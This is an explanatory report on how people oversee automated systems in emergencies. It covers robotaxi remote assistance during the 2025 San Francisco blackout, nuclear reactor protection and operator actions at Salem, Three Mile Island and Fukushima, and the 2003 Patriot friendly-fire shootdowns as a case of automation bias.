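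Waymo's remote assistants work from a general pool and do not watch particular cars. When a car sends a request, the system assigns it to an available person trained for that type of question. Some requests only involve checking whether anyone is in the car, while others involve finding a way round an obstacle. The car can reject a path the assistant suggests or wait before taking it, for example until a cyclist has passed. This reverses the usual arrangement, in which software advises and a person decides.

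Tesla gives its staff more power. The table compares the two companies, based on their letters to Markey from February and March 2026.

| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Usual role of remote staff | Answer the car's questions and suggest paths | Advise the car, change its path or send commands, such as a short nudge forwards |
| Direct control | Never used in service | Last resort; starts at 2 mph or less, with a limit of 10 mph |
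| Staff | About 70 on duty for more than 3,000 cars | Teams in Austin and Palo Alto; number not given |
| Poor connection | The car looks for a safe place to pull over | The car checks the connection before accepting commands |

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained employee prompt a car stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, staff had used the tool only in training.

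Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars is about one for every 43 cars. Waymo considers its staffing ratio confidential. This rough figure includes cars that are parked or charging, but only the assistants who are on duty.

Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a firefighter or one of its own field staff. But remote driving depends much more on the connection. It could also let an intruder take control of the car, which is one reason Aurora gives for leaving the function out.

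### Delay and wrong advice

Waymo says the median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half its assistants work. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds at 10 mph, Tesla's limit for remote driving, and more than 9 metres at 70 mph.

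A remote assistant's thinking time matters more than the transmission delay. Waymo says an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. If it took 5 seconds, a car at 70 mph would travel about 156 metres before receiving it, so Waymo does not rely on assistants to prevent collisions. They can only help with decisions that a car can safely postpone, such as whether to leave a junction where it has already stopped.

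Markey's office criticised Waymo for using staff abroad, partly because of the extra delay. This is a weak objection, because an extra 100 milliseconds makes little difference to an answer that takes several seconds. Its concern about qualifications is stronger. Waymo's staff in the Philippines need a Philippine driving licence, not an American one, although the company trains them on the road rules where its cars operate.

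The companies say their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. But the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office did not establish where the assistant worked or whether delay played a part. A car can use its sensors to check whether a suggested path is clear, but it has less to go on in recognising a wrong answer when it requested help because it could not interpret the scene.

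### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In some cases they also ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. In a filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) gives this sequence:

- **12 p.m.** The first signals go dark. Waymo reports no notable problems for the next few hours.
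- **About 3 p.m.** Waymo begins to call some cars back because its own facilities have lost power.
- **About 5 p.m.** Confirmation requests rise far above their usual number, and assistants take longer to answer. Some cars wait at junctions.
- **About 5.55 p.m.** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area, and the company logged 1,593 stoppages, defined as halts of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, people had to retrieve the car. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, puts manual retrievals at 63 or more, which fits Waymo's percentage.

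Those figures do not give a failure rate for dark signals. Waymo says some of the stoppages had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. It had also objected, when regulators adopted the definition, that nobody could always tell whether a car had really needed help. SFCTA overstates the number of cars involved when it writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, because that figure counts stoppages and many cars must have stopped more than once.

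According to SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its filing, Waymo declined to speculate about how the emergency services had fared, but it knew of two cars that first responders had moved themselves.

City staff also struggled to reach the company. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the Department of Emergency Management, told a hearing in March 2026 that staff had called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one of them had spent 53 minutes on hold. She said problems with the cars began almost immediately, whereas Waymo describes several hours without notable trouble. The two accounts are hard to reconcile because Waymo has not said how long its cars blocked traffic.

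Waymo at first would not disclose the number of stoppages. On 9 January its representative told regulators that the number was a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*. Waymo released the figure three weeks later.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" and said Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had problems. Waymo said it waited because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. That is reasonable, since a passenger left on a dark street may also be in danger, but the company could have stopped accepting new trips while it finished those in progress.

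### How short questions become long waits

A confirmation may take an assistant only a few seconds, but a shortage of assistants can still produce long waits. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they clear 80 requests a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute and reaches 600 after half an hour. A car that requests help at that point waits 7.5 minutes (600 ÷ 80).

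Ten more assistants would have prevented the backlog in this example. Without them, the backlog would remain after the surge. If requests fell to 60 a minute, the original 40 assistants would reduce the backlog by only 20 requests a minute and need another half hour to clear it.

According to Waymo's letter to Markey, its cars answer the vast majority of their own questions before an assistant replies, which normally reduces the load on remote staff. At dark signals, however, Waymo had designed the cars to wait for a reply.

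Real queues can be worse than the example because stopped cars cause congestion, which gives other cars more reasons to ask for help. Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may also lengthen the delays. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. If five cars are in a line, answering the fourth car's request doesn't help until the first has moved. Assistants who take requests strictly in order of arrival may therefore spend time on cars that cannot go anywhere.

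Remote driving would have been too slow for hundreds of confirmations, but it might have helped with the cars that people had to fetch. If each car took an operator three minutes to move, 40 operators could move 63 cars in six minutes. This would use 189 minutes of staff time, enough to answer 378 confirmation requests. Each car would also need a charged battery, a working connection and a clear path. Waymo's total includes cars that were parked out of the way, so not all needed moving urgently.

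### Why disasters strain remote help

A remote centre can serve many cars because they rarely all need help together. Suppose 800 cars each send one request every 20 minutes. The centre receives 40 requests a minute, and the 40 assistants in the earlier example can handle 80. If a blackout makes each car ask every 8 minutes, the centre receives 100 a minute, which is more than the assistants can handle.

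The same disaster can also cut the centre off from the cars. Mobile phone masts need electricity, and their backup power may run out. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly independent parts at once. In San Francisco the power cut darkened the traffic signals and shut down some of Waymo's facilities, and the traffic jams made it harder for crews to reach stranded cars. The connection seems to have held, since Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests. Smith points out that if the wireless network had failed too, the cars could have received no help.

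Waymo has remote centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and if one fails, the others take over its work. This protects against a power cut at a centre but not in the city where the cars are.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman also argue that companies should need further permits as their fleets grow, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Tying permits to fleet size makes sense because fifty stalled cars spread across a city are a nuisance, but several hundred can close its main roads, even if each car is as reliable as before. Waymo acknowledged that it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and needed to adapt them to its present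 scale.

### The Cruise crash and the danger of pulling over

Waymo's cars are meant to find a safe place to pull over when they cannot get help. UN Regulation 185 calls this one kind of "mitigated risk condition". Pulling over is usually better than stopping in a lane, but it made an accident worse in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, but then automatically began to pull over while she was trapped underneath, and dragged her about 6 metres. Regulators took away Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations.

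The software responded as though the car had been in a minor collision and should clear the road. A human driver who had just hit somebody would probably have got out to look. The car had already stopped, so a person had time to check the scene before it moved again.

Waymo alerts its remote staff to a possible collision within about 100 milliseconds and asks them to confirm it. According to its letter to Markey, the car will pull over with or without their confirmation. This keeps the car from blocking a lane when staff are slow or the connection fails, but preventing another accident like Cruise's then depends on the car detecting a person underneath it.

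Requiring approval before a car moves makes more sense after a collision than at a dark signal. After a collision, moving too soon can kill someone, and few cars are likely to need approval at once. In the blackout, hundreds of cars needed approval to go through dark signals, which they had generally done safely, and every delay obstructed other people.

### What police and firefighters can order

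Robotaxis also have to obey people outside the company. A police officer directing traffic can override the signals and the car's planned route only if the car recognises the officer's gestures. In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents. In one of them, the journalist Andrew Hawkins said in KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), a car came very close to a highway patrol officer and failed to recognise hand signals to get out of the way.

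First responders can move a stalled car by hand, as they did at least twice during the blackout. This works without the company's help, but it takes them away from the emergency. At the March hearing, a deputy fire chief described a Waymo that had entered an area it was supposed to avoid, and a firefighter went to deal with it in person (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). City officials and Waymo agreed that the company relies too much on first responders' help.

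A California law known as AB 1777 lets first responders ask a company to apply an emergency geofence, an area on a digital map that its cars must not enter. One message can redirect a whole fleet, so firefighters do not have to telephone about each car. A geofence is less useful once a car has stalled inside the area, because somebody still has to get it out. The company must also send the geofence to its cars quickly, over a network that may be damaged.

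The state's rules also limit how long first responders should wait for an answer. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the required 30 seconds with the wait of more than 50 minutes during the blackout. Waymo said the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers on the hotline, which suggests that the two services shared staff or procedures. The city made only 31 calls, far fewer than the cars' requests, so a small dedicated team might have answered them promptly. The person who answers must also be able to get the car moved.

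San Francisco cannot set these rules. The DMV and the California Public Utilities Commission regulate robotaxis, so the city can only press them and the companies to act. There are no federal standards for remote assistance. Markey's office has announced a bill that would cover where remote staff are located, their qualifications, the delay in their connections, and reporting.

### Changes since the blackout and further failures

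Waymo has changed how its cars respond to a large power cut. An internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase. Staff can then mark an area as blacked out, which lets cars there cross dark signals without requesting confirmation, so one human decision can replace hundreds of separate approvals.

The change makes sense if the cars were already crossing dark signals safely. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging, but Waymo has not said how many of them an assistant confirmed or how often an assistant told a car to wait. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell how much safety the confirmations added. Waymo also promised better training for hotline staff and a system for handling the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the city's supervisors when it would be able to respond faster in an emergency.

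The next large failure happened without a blackout, on 4 July 2026, when crowds and traffic built up around a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. More than 30 Waymos got stuck in the only parking area for the show, while others stopped in traffic lanes and trapped shuttle buses, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Several ran out of battery, according to The Next Web's *Waymo's robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026). Remote assistants could not get these cars moving by giving them directions, because the batteries needed recharging.

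The president of the local firefighters' union said that when the first car in a line cannot determine how to proceed, the rest stop behind it. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies prove that they can handle extraordinary conditions as well as ordinary ones. Waymo answered that it had successfully served other big events, including World Cup matches. Waymo has a record of fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but this does not resolve the mayor's concern, because a stopped car can still block an ambulance.

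Rain caused the next stoppages. On 18 November 2026 Waymo cars blocked flooded streets in San Francisco, and the company suspended service in the city at about 11 a.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. In May Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars after some drove into floodwater in Texas. Stopping at the edge of a flood is safer for passengers than driving in, but the stopped car may still obstruct other road users.

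Five days later, Waymo paused its service at 4 a.m. on 23 November, ahead of expected storms, after discussing the forecast with the mayor's office, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). Keeping the cars off the road avoids the queue for assistance and the need to retrieve stranded vehicles, but the company can do this only when it has warning. In an earthquake, the cars would already be in the streets, and Waymo would have to clear them from emergency routes while its staff faced a surge of requests and perhaps a failing mobile network.

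## Nuclear reactors: automatic shutdown first, operator judgement later

A nuclear reactor remains dangerous after it shuts down. The chain reaction ends almost at once, but radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the reactor's earlier output. If cooling fails, the fuel can melt within hours. Shutdown may have to happen within seconds, so designers automate it, but cooling the fuel can take days and often needs human judgement.

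### How the protection system works

In a pressurised water reactor, the most common type, control rods that absorb neutrons hang above the core. Their drive mechanisms need electricity to hold them up, so cutting the power makes the rods fall and stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this a trip or a scram. Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)* describes how it happens automatically in reactors designed by Westinghouse, an American manufacturer:

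1. Several instrument channels measure the same quantity, such as pressure or water level. A training text from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives two to four channels for each protective function, all physically separate.
2. A channel whose reading passes a set limit sends a signal to two independent sets of logic circuits.
3. Each set checks whether enough channels agree. If they do, it opens its own trip breaker, a heavy switch in the power supply to the rods.
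4. Opening either breaker cuts the power, and the rods fall.

Operators can also trip the reactor from the control room, whatever the channels show. The *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, written for two reactors planned in Texas, describes four divisions of sensors and automatic logic, plus two divisions of manual shutdown controls.

Many reactors have four sensor channels and shut down automatically when at least two signal a problem. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* gives two reasons for using several sensors: technicians can test them while the reactor is running, and one faulty sensor can't shut it down needlessly. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 100 chance of raising a false alarm during a harmless disturbance. About 4 per cent of such disturbances would shut the reactor down if one alarm were enough, but only about 0.06 per cent would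 if two were required.

### Why identical channels can fail together

The more dangerous failure is the opposite one, when the reactor needs to shut down and too few channels respond. Suppose that each of four channels fails once in 100 demands and that the failures are unrelated. Two channels must work, so the system fails only if three or four of them fail:

4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

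That is about 4 failures in a million demands. But channels that share a design and are maintained by the same technicians can also fail for the same reason. If 5 per cent of each channel's failures come from a common cause that disables all four at once, that cause adds 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 500 failures in a million demands. The table compares some remedies, using the same invented figures.

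| Design | Failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| Four channels, unrelated failures only | About 4 |
| Four channels with the common cause | About 500 |
| Five channels with the common cause | About 500 |
| Four channels with the common cause, plus a different kind of backup that fails once in 100 demands | About 5 |

A fifth identical channel makes almost no difference, because the common cause disables it too. The backup reduces failures a hundredfold, although it is no more reliable than a single channel. It achieves this reduction only if it fails for different reasons than the channels do. A technician who sets every instrument in the plant to the wrong limit could disable both systems.

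### Salem and the second way to open a breaker

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey was starting up at 20 per cent power when the water in its steam generators fell too low. The protection system correctly sent a trip signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators had seen the level dropping and tripped the reactor by hand about 3 seconds later. Three days later, at 12 per cent power, both breakers failed again, and the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, according to the plant's *Licensee Event Report* (1983).

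The manual trip worked because it had a second way to open the breakers. Each breaker had an undervoltage coil, which opened it when the coil lost power, and a shunt coil, which opened it when the coil received power. The automatic signal acted only on the undervoltage coil, whose latch had jammed in both breakers. The manual control acted on both coils. If the designers had wired it to the undervoltage coil alone, the breakers would have stayed closed even though the operators acted in time.

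NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), issued on the day of the second failure, lists two earlier cases of similar jamming at Salem and others at four other plants. Each affected only one of the two breakers, so the automatic trip still worked. In 1974, after a breaker failed a test at another plant, Westinghouse had recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication. NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the Salem failures to excessive wear from improper maintenance.

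The operators' success on 22 February also hid the fault. Staff investigated why someone had tripped the reactor by hand and missed the evidence that the breakers had failed first. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106*, they restarted the plant with both breakers still defective, and the NRC fined the owners $850,000 for it, its largest fine up to then.

A later risk analysis, NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, shows how much a common cause mattered. In its model, one breaker normally has a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of failing. If failures were independent, both breakers would fail about twice in a million demands. But the second breaker has a 19 per cent chance of failing if the first has failed, which raises the figure to about 280 in a million. The analysis also assumes that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand 1 time in 10, which makes them a useful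 backup but far less reliable than the breakers.

After Salem, the NRC required plants of this type to send the automatic signal to the shunt coil as well. It also required separate tests of the different ways to trip a reactor. If a test operates both coils together, the breaker opens even if only one works, so a jammed latch can go unnoticed.

### Digital protection and a different kind of backup

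Software makes common-cause failures harder to rule out. Four computers running the same program may share an error, so one unusual combination of readings could make them all fail even when every sensor works correctly. Even extensive testing cannot cover every combination.

Since 1993, NRC policy has required applicants to analyse how a shared fault could affect digital protection systems. If the fault could disable a safety function, applicants must provide a different means of performing that function or another function that gives equivalent protection. The policy also calls for manual controls that do not depend on the protection computers, which fits the experience at Salem. In 2023 the commissioners relaxed the policy somewhat, allowing applicants to use risk analysis to justify measures other than such a backup. This avoids the expense of a second system where it would add little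 safety, but the case for omitting it may depend on uncertain estimates of rare software failures.

One such backup is in use at the Sanmen and Haiyang plants in China, whose AP1000 reactors Westinghouse designed. In *Development, Application and Licensing of FPGA Based Safety Systems*, Tuite and Carvajal describe the system, which is based on a chip with circuits that engineers configure for a particular job. They say such designs are simpler than comparable ones built around a general-purpose processor. Both work for Westinghouse, which sells the system, but the case for a different backup doesn't depend on its being better than the main system.

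### The 30-minute convention

After the rods fall, pumps and valves may have to operate to keep water reaching the core. Regulators do not want a plant's safety to depend on operators doing this in the first minutes. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic systems to deal with a fault for about 30 minutes without human help. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are stressed, face many alarms and do not yet fully understand what has happened.

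ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle, intended to make engineers build large enough safety systems, for example with enough cooling water. It is not an estimate of how long operators need. Suppose an alarm sounds at 2 p.m., the operators have a plan by 2.12, and starting a spare pump takes them 8 minutes. They may start the pump at 2.12, but the safety analysis has to assume that they wait until 2.30 and finish at 2.38, so the automatic systems must keep the reactor safe until then. If working out a plan takes 35 minutes, the analysis has to assume they start at 2.35. This is a stricter version of the time test, because it adds a delay even for operators who could respond sooner.

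Countries and international bodies apply the idea differently. ONR counts the time from when the plant alerts the operator, while WENRA, the association of western European regulators, counts it from the fault itself. If the alert comes 3 minutes after the fault, the British version protects the plant for 3 minutes longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. It wants the chosen time justified for each design.

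In the United States, a 1984 standard set simple time requirements to help designers choose between operator action and automatic protection, according to *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*. The current standard, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), gives methods for calculating and validating the time for each action. A calculated time can be more accurate than a fixed one, but its accuracy depends on how well the analyst predicts how people will behave under stress.

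ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who is already at the controls can respond to an alarm sooner, because the faults are few and obvious and the right action is always to stop. Tripping the reactor at Salem was similar, because the operators had one clear action. An unnecessary shutdown would have cost the owners money but put few people at risk.

Under ONR's principles, operators may start a safety system before it starts automatically, and they may intervene if it fails. But the design should not let them switch off or weaken a correctly working safety system while the protection signal is still present.

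### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why a regulator might want such a restriction. On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators of the plant's second reactor stopped. The automatic systems shut the reactor down and later started emergency cooling, as they should have.

| Time from start | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor trips |
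| 13 seconds | A relief valve that should close sticks open, and cooling water escapes |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps start automatically and inject about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute |
| About 4.5 minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the flow to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Someone closes a backup valve, which stops the leak |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restore the full flow, but only for 18 minutes |

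The operators cut the flow because of the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The level was rising, and they had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, because the pressure would then be hard to control. They took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water. In fact, water in the reactor was turning to steam, which pushed the remaining water into the pressuriser. The level reading was probably accurate, but it no longer indicated how much water covered the core. The plant had no instrument to measure that, according to the NRC's account of the accident.

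The control panel also misled them about the valve. A light went out when the valve lost the power that held it open, and the operators assumed that it had closed. More than 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would not have been damaged if the operators had not interfered with the flow of emergency cooling water. Other investigations therefore blamed operator error. The Commission agreed that the operators' actions had led to the damage but did not think this explained the fundamental causes, because the plant and the training had contributed to the operators' confusion.

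In September 1977, before the Three Mile Island accident, a valve had stuck open in the same way at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators regained control. Neither the manufacturer, the owner nor the NRC passed the lesson on to similar plants, according to the Belfer Center's *Public Policy Recommendations from the Control Room of the Three Mile Island* (2019). Lion Air's engineers likewise did not learn how the previous flight's crew had stopped MCAS the evening before the crash.

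If Three Mile Island had followed ONR's present principle, the operators could not have cut the flow while the protection signal persisted, and the core would probably have survived. The same principle could also let a false signal keep a system running when the operators have good reason to stop it. MCAS did harm in this way, but the danger is smaller in a reactor whose protection signal requires several channels to agree.

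Thirty minutes to think would not have been enough by itself. The crew overlooked signs of the leak for more than two hours, including high temperatures in the pipe below the valve, which they attributed to an older, minor leak. Accounts differ on who suggested closing the backup valve. It may have been the manufacturer's representative, who asked about it by telephone, or a supervisor arriving for the next shift. One operator testified that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try.

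### Fukushima and decisions beyond the design

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 triggered an automatic shutdown of the three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the control rods went in as intended. At Unit 1, a cooling system that needed no pumps started automatically. The operators stopped it after about ten minutes because the reactor was cooling faster than their procedures allowed, and then switched it on and off to control the temperature. It was off when the tsunami arrived, less than an hour after the earthquake. The flood knocked out nearly all the plant's emergency generators and much of its battery power, so the staff could not operate the system normally or tell what state it was in.

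The plant had several generators, but many were low enough for one flood to reach them. The staff had to improvise, connecting car batteries to instruments to get readings and using fire engines to pump water into the reactors.

By the evening of 12 March, Unit 1 had run out of readily available fresh water, and staff began to inject seawater, which would ruin the reactor for future use. An executive of the plant's owner, TEPCO, was at the prime minister's office and told the plant's manager, Masao Yoshida, to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved the injection. Yoshida quietly told his staff to keep pumping, then announced over a video link to headquarters that he was ordering them to stop.

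Yoshida had good grounds for this. He knew the state of the plant better than the executive did, and the order was given because an approval was missing, not because there was new information about the reactor. An interruption could have made the damage worse, and losing a reactor that was probably beyond saving mattered little. But the decision is weaker evidence for human judgement than its fame suggests, because TEPCO's later analyses indicate that most of the fuel in Unit 1 had already melted and that much of the water never reached it.

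The nearby Fukushima Daini plant fared better. The Belfer Center commentary credits its manager and 200 staff with bringing four reactors to a safe, cold state despite an almost total loss of power. However, Daini still had one working outside power line, so the staff's actions do not fully explain the better outcome.

No automatic system could have made these repairs, because nobody had designed one for a plant in that condition. ONR does not apply its 30-minute expectation to accidents this severe, but it tells inspectors to treat claims about early operator action during such accidents with considerable caution. Operators have experienced these events only in exercises and limited simulations.

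### AI in control rooms

Regulators have so far said more about how existing rules apply to AI than about what AI may do in a control room. Between June 2023 and October 2024, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guidance documents. In February 2025, an NRC data scientist said the agency was considering more specific requirements (Nextgov, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI*, 2025). In November 2026, the NRC still described the framework as generally sufficient for AI, with some areas that might need clarification. The agency now often writes "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026 (NRC, *Super Intelligence*).

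*Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, an opinion article in Fierce Network, objects that the NRC calls its rules sufficient but has written none for AI. The criticism is only partly fair, because general rules on testing and backups would still apply to an AI system that performed a safety function. But tests justify approving a system only if it behaves the same way afterwards, and a system that keeps learning may not. In a later Fierce Network article, the same critic welcomed the NRC's new research on verifying AI but warned that the government had proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by about 8 per cent.

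The NRC's own research examples include planning inspections and analysing regulatory documents, where people have time to catch a mistake. International work has moved closer to plant operation. In April 2026, an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project reported on the use of AI to monitor nuclear plants in real time, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026).

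An AI monitor could be useful while automatic systems protect the plant and operators work out what has gone wrong. At Three Mile Island, it might have flagged the combination of falling pressure and a rising water level as a sign of a possible leak. A simpler program with a fixed rule could have done the same if somebody had thought to write the rule. A learning system might recognise combinations that nobody had anticipated, but it would be hard to test on them in advance, and a confident wrong diagnosis could lead operators to shut off cooling again.

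## When people trust a machine too much or too little in an emergency

A control-room computer's diagnosis, right or wrong, affects the outcome only if the operators act on it, and whether they do depends partly on how much they trust the machine. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could come to harm. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving an autopilot on or following an arrow to an exit.

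People may trust a machine without relying on it, for instance because they have no time to switch it on. They may also rely on a machine they distrust because the alternative looks worse. Khan and Buck (2019), in *Role of Effective Communication in Trust Building*, describe an online game in which 147 people chose how many images to hand over to an automatic target detector. The detector's reliability affected both how many images they handed over and how much they said they trusted it. After each round, players read a message attributing the detector's errors to the detector itself, its developers or somebody else's software. This attribution affected the trust players reported, but the researchers report no such effect on their use of the detector.

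Lee and See use "calibration" to mean how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do, but the person's reliance on the machine matters more for safety. Overtrust means relying on the machine too much for the situation, and undertrust means relying on it too little.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is a subtraction:

gap = person's estimate of the machine's reliability − its actual reliability

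Suppose a car can handle 70 per cent of roadworks. A driver who thinks it can handle 95 per cent overtrusts it by 25 percentage points, and one who thinks it can handle 50 per cent undertrusts it by 20. These figures are not exact in practice, so researchers treat a driver's trust as well calibrated if the error falls within a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 points either way, estimates from 60 to 80 per cent would count as calibrated.

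Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built this measure into a chatbot that recalculates the gap as people use it. Fifteen people worked through a total of 144 steps in hiring, financial or legal tasks. The software estimated each person's trust mainly from whether they accepted the chatbot's answers, and gave less weight to their ratings. An observer secretly introduced mistakes or corrections and scored how each one affected the chatbot's trustworthiness. The band was 6 to 8 points either way and narrowest for legal work, where the researchers wanted the most sensitive measure.

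The experiment showed that software can track such a gap while people work, but that the measurement can be misleading. The chatbot's starting score of 92.5 per cent came from a general-knowledge test of the underlying model. Participants' starting scores averaged about 66 per cent, so all 15 sessions began in apparent undertrust, before anyone had used the chatbot. The gap was outside the band on 103 of the 144 steps, and legal work had the smallest share of these despite its narrow band. When the observer made the chatbot worse, the person's trust score did not change in 16 of 25 cases.

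Ding and colleagues do not claim that their system improves anyone's calibration, and none of the tasks was an emergency. The machine's score was also based on an observer's judgement rather than a count of right and wrong answers, so a large gap could mean that the observer was wrong and the participant was right.

A person who follows a machine's advice exactly as often as it is right can still behave dangerously. Suppose a machine gives the right advice in 95 emergencies out of 100, and two people each follow it 95 times. The first rejects the five wrong answers and makes no mistakes. The second rejects five answers at random, and on average follows nearly five wrong answers and rejects nearly five right ones. That makes between nine and ten mistakes, compared with five for someone who always follows the machine.

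A machine's average reliability also mostly reflects its performance in routine situations. Suppose a machine copes with all of 990 routine situations but only 4 out of 10 emergencies, making it 99.4 per cent reliable overall. An operator who assumes it is 99 per cent reliable in every situation is almost right about the average but overestimates its reliability in emergencies by 59 percentage points. Lee and See use "specificity" to describe trust that varies with the function a machine is performing and with changes in the situation. Specific trust is hard to develop for emergencies because most people have seen the machine deal with few or none.

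### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles at those it classes as threats. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In semi-automatic mode, it picks out the threats, but an operator has to order each launch. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Army guidance from 2002 made automatic mode the default. The guidance noted that operators have very little time to decide when a ballistic missile is approaching.

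On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that Patriot had classed the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's. The criteria for this class were broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment should have answered a radio challenge with a code for friendly aircraft but did not respond, probably because of a fault. The battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so its crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than usual.

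The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. That was plenty of time to withhold a launch, but they had little information for checking the system's classification. The board thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms.

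On 2 April, a Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had been ordered to make their launchers ready, not to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The crew could have stopped it but did not realise that they needed to.

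In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Kahn and colleagues report that the board found a series of human and machine failures, and judged the system's operating philosophy, procedures, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. The board also compared the nine ballistic missiles Patriot had engaged with the about 41,000 sorties coalition aircraft had flown.

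With those numbers, even a very accurate classifier is dangerous. If it mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would report about four false missiles along with the nine real ones. Nearly a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft, even though the system had classed 99.99 per cent of the sorties correctly. A crew that knew only the 99.99 per cent figure would trust the warning far too much.

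Kahn and colleagues attribute the crews' behaviour to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes despite contrary evidence. People with this bias may follow a wrong instruction or fail to act because the machine has not raised an alarm. One researcher they quote concluded that a semi-automatic system is in effect fully automatic when poorly trained people operate it.

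Automation bias is only part of the explanation for the Tornado's loss. The crew believed a missile was heading for them, and waiting could have killed them if they had been right, so firing was not obviously unreasonable with the information they had. The more serious mistakes came earlier, when the Army accepted such broad criteria, trained crews to trust them, and sent a battery into action without the equipment to check what its crew saw.

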